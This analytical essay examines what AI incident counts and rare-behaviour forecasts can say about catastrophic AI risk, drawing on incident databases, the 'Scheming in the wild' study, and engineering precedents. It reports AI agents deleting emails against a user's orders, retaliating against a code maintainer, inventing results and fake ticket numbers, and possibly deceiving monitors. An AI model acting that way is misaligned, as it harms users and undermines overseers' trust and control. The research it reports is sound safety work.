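The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Editors review submissions and decide whether AI was involved enough to include them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022. Manual review improves the records but is slow, and coverage leans toward English-language media and conspicuous cases.

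The count can also rise because of what an editor chooses to search for. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading clusters among them as a measure of how often harms occur. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had led Atherton to search back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Other entries describe incidents from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

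The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, finds its entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor then picks out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could have (hazards). Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months.

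The OECD monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, while the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached Incident 1697.

The OECD monitor measures news coverage. For example, in August 2026 it added an entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because newspapers had reported a rise in another organization's incident count. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate procedure for entries from before November 2024, so treating 2020 to 2026 as one series is risky. The OECD also says on the monitor's main page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

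### *Scheming in the wild*

News coverage is a poor way to find AI systems that act against their users, because an agent that wipes a programmer's files seldom makes the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, instead searched the social network X for cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system.

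The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with words suggesting scheming, shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. A bare claim with no screenshot gets a 2. A 4 means there is some evidence of unusual behavior, but an innocent explanation is still plausible. A 5, the threshold for inclusion, means a transcript or screenshot clearly shows something that looks like misalignment or concealment, and ordinary error is a less plausible explanation. A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious behavior that is strategic and covert. In all, 895 posts reached the threshold,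 and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have cut the total to 182. Of those, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

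Many of the 698 incidents are also not scheming in the full sense, since an incident could qualify by showing either misalignment or concealment without the other. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly asked for anything like this.

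In other incidents, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop, and a Chinese model pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. Over several months, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

Most of the harm was minor or reversible. One user lost everything on a drive, including years of photographs, and an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. Someone tricked another agent into handing over about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. The most serious case is a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot validated a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide.

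Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case in their search of X. That is weak reassurance, because a catastrophe caused by AI would have been known without the search. The absence of any case scored 9 is more informative, since it suggests that deployed models were not often scheming in serious ways that their users could see.

They also acknowledge that the worst harms are the hardest to attribute to scheming, because an agent can delete a database by misunderstanding an instruction as well as by defying one. Several entries include an admission that the user extracted afterward. One system, for example, invented trading results and later explained that it did so "to sound authoritative." The invented results are good evidence that the system misled its user, but its explanation is poor evidence of why, as was ChatGPT's apology in the Irwin case.

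The count rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The think tank now keeps a running count, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes one case in which an agent bumped another gym member off a waiting list to get its user into a morning class. The user had not asked for this and didn't know.

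The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to a Chinese news report, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026) is typical of the coverage that followed.

The count doubled from June to July, but June's count was unusually low. The total for 2026 stood at 1,664 in late August, an average of more than 200 incidents a month. If the Observatory still counts incidents as *Scheming in the wild* did, July had about 10 a day, the same as the month that ended on March 12.

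### Use, harm per use and reporting

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Only harm per use shows whether AI systems are getting worse, or whether people are using them in worse ways. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use of AI doubled over that period and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by about 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78).

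Other assumptions give very different answers for the same 55% rise:

| Use of AI | Share of harms reported | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | up 55% |
| doubles | unchanged | down 22% |
| doubles | rises by half | down 48% |
| doubles | falls by a third | up 17% |

Choosing between these requires figures that aren't public. It also isn't obvious how to measure use. The number of users may be good enough for chatbot harms, but hours of agent work would be a better measure for files deleted by agents, because one programmer can leave a dozen running overnight. Neither measure helps much with deepfake fraud, whose victims may never have used AI.

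Reporting can change quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tracks the public catalog of security flaws in software. In July 2026, notable organizations published around 2,500 flaws rated high or critical, about five times the monthly record from before April. Anthropic announced a model in April that could find such flaws by itself, and AI companies had started using their models to look for them. Many of the flaws must have been there for years, since software can hardly have become five times worse in a few months. Epoch AI's count covers only severe flaws, so a count limited to serious cases can still be affected by how hard people look.

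Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking a sample of organizations the same question every year. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, summarized by Stanford HAI, the share of organizations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among the organizations with incidents, however, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that affected organizations had more incidents, though the answers still depend on what managers notice and are willing to admit.

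Total harm can rise even when harm per use falls. If use doubles and harm per use falls by 22%, there are still about 55% more incidents. Similarly, deaths per mile driven on American roads fell for decades in the twentieth century while the total number of deaths rose. The total matters for decisions such as how many fraud investigators a government should hire.

The total also matters for catastrophic risk. Suppose each hour of agent work carries a tiny chance of starting a catastrophe. If agents do twice as much work and the chance per hour falls by 22%, the overall chance still rises by about 55%. But we can't tell from the incident records how large the hourly chance is, or whether it rises and falls with the rate of small incidents.

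Under-reporting can also hide a rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate of scheming-related behavior is almost certainly higher than their data suggests, because many professionals can't share company transcripts and many users don't recognize the behavior. If the share that goes unreported is constant, it doesn't affect the trend. But if models get better at concealment, users will miss more of their deceptions, and those won't be reported. A falling count could then mean either that models deceive users less often or that they hide it better.

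### Whether people are just posting more

An increase in posting about misbehaving AI can't explain the whole rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked this by measuring the number of posts on the subject, which rose 1.7-fold. If the mix of posts had stayed the same, incidents would have grown from 65 in the first month to about 111 in the last, but there were 319. As a share of the posts that passed the first filter, incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%, a change far too large to be random day-to-day variation.

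That leaves a nearly threefold increase (4.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9), and wider use of agents could explain much of it. OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, was released in November 2025, so few if any people were using it in the first month, yet it appears in several of the incidents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models for agent work during the same period. An agent with access to someone's computer can delete files, which a simple chatbot can't, and its logs make convincing screenshots. If people were using agents for three times as much work by March, that could account for the remaining rise without any change in how agents behave.

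The baseline for the comparison is also questionable. More than 99% of the posts that passed the first filter fell short of the threshold for an incident, because that filter deliberately let in doubtful cases. Growth in this pool therefore mostly tracks general interest in AI misbehavior. The comparison can't rule out that people also became more likely to post clear evidence of the same problems. For example, someone whose agent deleted a folder in March may have been much more likely to post a clear screenshot than someone with the same problem the previous October, because similar posts had gone viral in between.

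Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' own tendencies as possible causes, and say their method cannot reliably track the last. According to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory similarly warns that the spread of AI tools and users' willingness to talk about problems both affect its July figures.

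The 1.7-fold comparison therefore answers the crudest version of the objection but not the stronger ones. The OECD's statistic that incidents make up a falling share of AI news has a similar flaw, although it points the other way. AI news includes product launches and stock prices, so in a boom the share could fall even while harm per use was rising. Both comparisons divide by how much people talk about AI when they should divide by how much people use it.

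AI companies could settle much of this, because they know how much work their agents do. The Observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. If they regularly published the number of incidents per million hours of agent work, using a definition fixed in advance, that would be better evidence than a count of posts on X.

### Severity

Even if all of that were solved and a count measured harm per use exactly, every incident would still count equally. One of Atherton's 148 entries is a name-reading system that skipped and misannounced graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another is a targeting system reportedly implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school. The largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25, while AI agents and cybersecurity together have 11. An increase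 in fake celebrity endorsements alone could double the total without any additional deaths.

A project at MIT uses language models to rate the severity of every incident in the database and to sort them by cause. It found that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness declined. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voice or images. Much of the growth in this database therefore comes from people using AI to deceive others, which makes it mainly evidence about malicious use.

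A severity-weighted series would add up damage instead of entries. Someone would first have to put deaths, financial losses and humiliation on a common scale, which is partly a moral judgment. Raters would then have to agree with one another, and so far they don't agree well. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated 10 incidents for 10 kinds of harm. Their agreement was only 0.31, compared with 0.70 on the same scale for the two judges of scheming posts. Several language models agreed at least that well with the experts' eventual consensus, but 0.31 is a low standard. The pilot was tiny, and incomplete incident reports probably caused some of the disagreement.

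A total weighted by damage would be unsteady even with better ratings. Suppose a year has 100 incidents that each do 1 unit of damage and one that does 1,000. If the small incidents double, the count rises by 99% and total damage by only 9%. If a second large incident occurs instead, the count rises by 1% and total damage by 91%. Large incidents account for almost all of the weighted total but very little of the count, and they are too rare to reveal a trend from one year to the next.

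The 0-to-9 scores in *Scheming in the wild* don't solve this problem, because they mainly grade the strength of the evidence. InternetUA reports that the share of cases in the Observatory's data with more serious consequences has risen. If consistent ratings confirm that rise, it is more worrying than the doubling between June and July.

### What a count can support

If the individual entries are sound, incident counts are good evidence of exposure and give a lower bound on it. They can also reveal new kinds of failure, which takes only one well-documented case. Before *Scheming in the wild*, much of the evidence that AI systems deceive people or defy instructions came from experiments, and critics could reply that the researchers had set up artificial situations or prompted the models to play a villain. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was submitting code to a real software project, and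 its instructions didn't explicitly call for retaliation. Even one case like this weakens the critics' reply, and I think such cases support the trend-line argument better than the 4.9-fold rise does.

A count can also show that a safeguard is failing, if the same harm keeps occurring after people have tried to stop it. Judges have been punishing lawyers for citing cases invented by AI since 2023. Yet Atherton's batch includes reported AI-related errors in filings by Boies Schiller and Sullivan & Cromwell, two of the best-known US law firms. Sanctions and professional embarrassment have not been enough to stop these errors, although we can't tell how much they have helped without knowing how many lawyers now use AI.

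Use of AI is growing quickly, so the number of incidents would almost certainly rise whether or not AI was on a dangerous path. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the rise barely changes an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

None of these records measures the rate of serious misbehavior per hour of agent work. A rise in that rate would be much stronger evidence, because on a safe path we would expect developers to be bringing it down. To illustrate with invented numbers, if such a rise had a probability of 0.6 on the dangerous path and 0.3 otherwise, a 5% estimate that we are on the dangerous path would increase to about 9.5%.

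## Estimating rare disasters from frequent small ones

No one has seen an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate how often one happens by counting past cases. Astronomers have the same problem with asteroids large enough to end a civilization, but they can estimate fairly well how often one hits the Earth. They count small impacts, which are common, and work out how much rarer the large ones must be. If the same method worked for AI, researchers could use a good record of small harms to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and there would be much less disagreement about the risk.

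An asteroid about a meter across burns up in the atmosphere every couple of weeks. In 2013, one about 20 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometers across. Astronomers estimate how often asteroids of intermediate sizes hit by counting lunar craters and the asteroids found in telescope surveys, and the estimates lie close to a fairly smooth curve.

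Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject every published probability of extinction from AI as a guide for governments, but they accept such estimates for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as impact energy rises, and physics gives the energy at which an impact would become a global catastrophe. They stress that the method works only because asteroids are a purely physical system.

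The extrapolation works only if the same process produces small and large events. The relation between the size of events and how often they occur, called the size-frequency law, must also hold over time and continue past the largest event on record. The record must be complete enough to show that relation. Asteroids meet these conditions, and they don't react to anything we do.

Even here, people need to rely on the average frequency only when they can't inspect the individual hazards. Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 kilometers across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century, but below 1 in 150 million in the next one, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of that size near the Earth and none is on course to hit it.

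### The power law

For many kinds of events, including earthquakes, the size-frequency law is close to a power law:

N(x) = N₀ (x/x₀)^(−a)

N(x) is the number of events of size x or more, and N₀ is the number of size x₀ or more. The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as size increases. If a is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common.

Suppose a record contains 1,000 events that each killed at least one person, so N₀ is 1,000 and x₀ is 1. With a = 1, the expected number of events that kill a million people, over a period as long as the record, is 1,000 × 1,000,000^(−1) = 0.001. Other exponents give very different answers:

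| Exponent a | Expected events with a million deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | about 0.000016 |

The estimates in the top and bottom rows differ about 4,000-fold, although one exponent is less than twice the other. The extrapolation spans a factor of a million, so an error of d in a changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000,000^d.

If 1,000 events follow the law exactly, they are enough to estimate the exponent quite well. The standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events, or about 0.03, and an error of that size changes the answer by a factor of about 1.5. With ten events the standard error is about 0.3, so the whole table lies within one standard error of the middle row.

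Gaps in the record distort the estimate more, and when small events are missing, they make it too high. Suppose the true exponent is 1 and the record includes all ten of the events with at least 100 deaths, but only 250 events in total instead of 1,000, because most of the small ones went unreported. Large events then look less unusual than they are. A line through those two counts gives an exponent of 0.7, and the expected number of million-death events is 0.016, which is 16 times too high. The public hears about large harms more reliably than small ones, so a naive extrapolation from AI incident databases would tend to exaggerate the risk of catastrophe.

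Extrapolating from small events to large ones also requires assuming that the curve keeps its shape. A power law and a lognormal curve, which bends downward, can fit the same small events about equally well but differ enormously in how often they predict events that kill a million people.

### Terrorist attacks and dragon kings

Terrorism is a harder case than asteroids because people cause it and other people try to stop it. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) fitted a power law and alternative curves to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as September 11, 2001, during that period. On this estimate, September 11 was not an outlier, and they expected the risk over the following decade to be about the same.

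This serious attempt used an unusually long record, and its estimates still span a factor of three. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned how best to model such extremes and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Both assumptions are doubtful, because attackers copy each other's methods and airlines now lock cockpit doors. An extrapolation from AI incidents would have to reach much further, from a handful of deaths to millions, while the systems and the precautions change every few months.

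Even a perfect record of ordinary events doesn't help estimate extremes that arise in a different way. The physicist Didier Sornette calls such extremes "dragon kings" and gives Paris as one example. The sizes of French cities roughly follow a power law, but Paris is far larger than that pattern predicts, probably because it has been the seat of a centralized state for centuries. Sornette often traces dragon kings to feedback, as when falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further.

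If dragon kings are possible, an estimate based on small events is too low, and we can't detect the error from the record of those events. But Sornette argues that the separate process behind a dragon king may produce its own early signs, which could make it easier to predict than an ordinary extreme.

Deepfake frauds may well follow some size-frequency law. But an AI system that used each resource it seized to seize the next would cause a different kind of disaster from a very large fraud, and we could not estimate how often that happens from any amount of fraud data. People who expect this kind of catastrophe therefore have the least to gain from extrapolating incident counts, even though they are often the ones who cite them.

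### Accident triangles

Safety managers have been extrapolating from small accidents to serious ones for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio based on accident reports, with 29 accidents causing minor injuries and 300 causing none for every one that caused a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and got a different ratio, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many managers concluded that if they reduced small accidents, deaths would fall in proportion.

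A stable ratio of small harms to large ones doesn't establish that preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones. A city might have roughly the same number of bicycle thefts for every murder year after year, but better bicycle locks wouldn't prevent murders.

Later tests have produced mixed results. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) examined more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries tended to have more deaths later. But Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more nonfatal incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. Between 2009 and 2019, the rate of recorded injuries in American private industry fell by about a fifth, while the death rate for workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. The most likely explanation is that minor injuries predict deaths only where the same hazards cause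 both.

BP's refinery in Texas City is the standard example of what happens when they don't. In 2004 its injury rate was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for refineries. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

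Handrails and safety boots prevent falls and cuts but have no effect on the level of liquid in a tower. A panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that the plant itself was safe. Better evidence was available from earlier incidents at the plant. Over the previous decade the same stack had released flammable vapor eight times, and the liquid had risen too high during most of the tower's recent startups.

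An AI company could likewise nearly eliminate invented citations and rude answers without changing the chance that its agents break out of a test. A falling count of everyday failures would then be poor evidence about the risk of a disaster, as BP's injury rate was.

### How many barriers were left

Reactors melt down too rarely for nuclear engineers to learn much by counting meltdowns. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also studied precursors, which are minor events that complete some of the steps toward a major accident. For each one, its analysts estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too.

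Suppose a reactor has three safeguards, which fail when needed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, a fault that calls on all three leads to a meltdown with probability

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

If the first two safeguards have already failed, the probability of a meltdown is 0.02. That event adds as much to the estimated risk as 200 ordinary faults, although it adds only one to an incident count, just as each fault does. Adding up these probabilities for all of a year's events gives the average number of meltdowns to expect in such a year, even if none occurred.

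In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made the same mistake. That reactor was close to full power, and part of its core melted.

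NASA also had precursors before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and its managers took them as evidence of safety. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged them on several earlier flights. The design allowed for no damage, but every shuttle had returned, and managers claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eaten only about a third of the way into the ring. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, objected that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

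None of the 24 earlier flights had ended in disaster, but their O-ring damage gave engineers much more information about the risk. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 or so warmer ones. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used this record to estimate a probability of catastrophic failure of at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the Challenger launch.

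The attack on Hugging Face is probably the best candidate for a precursor in AI. Even if it got more than halfway to a takeover, as Cotra felt, the danger depends on how hard the remaining steps are. If two steps remain, the chance of a takeover is 25% when each step has an even chance of success, but 1 in 10,000 when each has a 1% chance.

Nuclear engineers know from long experience how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable figures for their safeguards, but *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the attack, gives some evidence that one of them, testing before release, was hardly a barrier to this kind of incident. The paper identifies the misaligned behaviors that led to the attack and reproduces them in hand-built environments. It notes that today's alignment tests don't look for most of these behaviors, and that the tests would probably have missed them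 anyway because testing takes so much skilled labor and time.

Multiplying probabilities is also less reliable for AI than for valves. An agent that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive a second one built on the same model, so the safeguards may fail together, and the true risk would be higher than the product. An analyst also has to list the possible accident sequences beforehand, but *OpenAI-HuggingFace* predicts that more capable and more widely used agents will cause new categories of incidents that nobody could have foreseen. For now, precursor analysis can help people rank AI incidents by how few safeguards were left, but it can't supply a believable probability of catastrophe.

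### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

AI researchers can test extrapolation properly in one setting, where a single model answers a very large number of prompts. Developers try a few thousand prompts before release, and then users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to try to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be.

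Their method gets information even from prompts that fail to produce anything harmful. Someone who asks a model the same dangerous question 10,000 times may get 9,999 refusals and one recipe. The share of answers that are harmful is the prompt's elicitation probability, and the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect that it rises in a regular way:

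−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n). The researchers estimate C and k from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least 1 in 100. The probability has risen from 10^(−3) to 10^(−2), so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 reaches about 1 in 22, and one in 100,000 reaches about 1 in 8. The developer could therefore have predicted, from a test in which hardly anything worked, that a larger set of prompts would include a fairly reliable way of getting the recipe.

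Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability. They acknowledge that these answers may not match what a model does on real tasks.

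These are good results for a hard problem, but the deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. They also drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails.

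The assumption about prompts has proved to be a weak point. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show mathematically that this can happen whenever deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. This is a small-scale version of Sornette's dragon king. A better curve wouldn't fix it, because the common prompts may carry no information about the rare ones.

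Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst failures lie on the line used to forecast them. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But in one run without their main safeguard, the forecast improved while the model got worse, as its highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

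*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure rare harmful answers with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as repeatedly sampling the original model. The researchers deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, sample harmful answers from it, and correct for how much rarer those answers are in the original. Such estimates matter because testing each request only once is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

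Innocent rewording also had huge effects. Another model, Phi-4, had about a 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. A paraphrase raised that to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among prompts they had held back, but those were mostly rewordings of the same 309 requests they had used to make the prediction. Predicting those is much easier than anticipating a new kind of request.

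*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that resembles the nuclear engineers' calculation. It breaks a very unlikely event into a series of milder ones and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. So far the researchers have applied it to models that ramble or repeat themselves, which wastes money but is not catastrophic. They warn that the probabilities depend on how they generate the prompts and are not estimates of how often users will see the behavior.

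OpenAI can use real users' prompts to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate than that assumption for most of the behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

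This method is useful for common misbehavior, but it is unlikely to detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues add that if new abilities create new dangers, old conversations may not bring them out at all.

All of this work estimates how often a model will produce a predefined kind of output. The chance that such an output leads to a disaster is a separate quantity, and nobody has thousands of small cases from which to estimate it.

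### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. People have proposed the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also think no theory is good enough to replace the missing data, so they consider the published probabilities guesses.

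In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median forecasting expert's 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Trusting the forecasters with the best records won't settle this, because an excellent record on elections doesn't show whether someone exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the more accurate one ahead.

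Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still act on a guess, and that stating a probability at least lets others see what would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day. Another puts the risk of extinction at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%. If the attack happens, it can multiply each person's estimate of extinction risk by at most 1 divided by the chance they had given the attack. The first estimate can therefore rise as much as 100-fold, to 1 in 10,000, while the second can't go above 12.5%.

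This is a good reason for people to write their forecasts down before the next incident, and it makes the disagreement about present harms much clearer. But it doesn't really answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasting as research but object to governments restricting what people may do based on numbers that nobody can justify.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collects dozens of reference classes and gets probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. He offers these probabilities as priors, or starting points, to adjust in light of other arguments.

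Much of the range comes from choices that data can't settle. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans spread across the world. If superhuman AI is to us as humans were to them, that suggests a risk of 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too and don't seem to have wiped out any species, so Freitas-Groff also divides the same 50% by the eight species of great apes, which gives 6%, and by about 450 species of primates, which gives 0.1%.

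Another reference class is earlier inventions that people could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, and with a standard statistical prior the estimated risk from the next one is 1 ÷ (2 + 2n), where n is the number of such inventions. Counting nine gives 5%, and counting about 80 gives 0.6%. Oddly, a longer list of frightening inventions makes the next one look safer, because humanity survived them all.

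Freitas-Groff also tried the trend-line argument literally, by fitting curves to the deaths in the AI Incident Database and extending them to 8 billion deaths. With a normal or lognormal curve, the chance that a serious incident would kill everyone was practically zero. With a power law, it was about 5 in a billion counting only people AI had killed directly, and about 1 in 80,000 including indirect deaths and people AI had helped to repress. None of the curves passed a test of fit. He counted at most a few dozen deadly incidents, or fewer than ten on a more reasonable count, and he calls the exercise uninformative. He is right, because ten events are too few to estimate even the exponent of a power law with any precision.

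The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of almost 1,700. This mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the choice of reference class determines the estimate, and we can't learn from the past which class is right. But even the lowest estimate isn't negligible. It is 100 times the one-in-a-million benchmark that American regulators have long used for acceptable cancer risk, and the disaster would affect everyone at once.

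The range of priors also limits what present harms can show about catastrophic risk. A harm with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, and a prior of 1 in 6 to about 23%. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 would need about 19 such harms, all independent, to reach 1 in 6.

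## Whether misbehaviour grows as models become more capable

Dario Amodei's forecast of a hijacked internet assumes that the next AI models will be about as misaligned as today's but much more capable. Incident counts can't test that assumption, because they combine old and new models and rise whenever people use either more. Testing it properly means giving successive generations of models the same opportunities to misbehave and recording how often each one does. Developers and government researchers have run many tests of roughly this kind since 2025. Some show misbehaviour rising in newer models, and others show it falling.

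### Rate, damage and opportunities

The harm to expect from a model's misbehavior is a product of three quantities:

expected harm = opportunities × rate of misbehavior × average damage

An opportunity is a task in which the model could do something harmful that nobody asked for. The rate is the share of opportunities in which the model does so, and the damage is how much harm it causes each time.

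How often a model misbehaves, how much damage it could do, and how many opportunities it has to misbehave need not rise or fall together. Developers can train a model to misbehave less often, but the damage it could do will usually grow with its abilities, because an agent that can repair a company's server can probably also break into one. A lower rate of misbehaviour can also create more opportunities for it, because customers give more work to models they have come to trust.

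Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Rate of misbehavior | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average damage | $100 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

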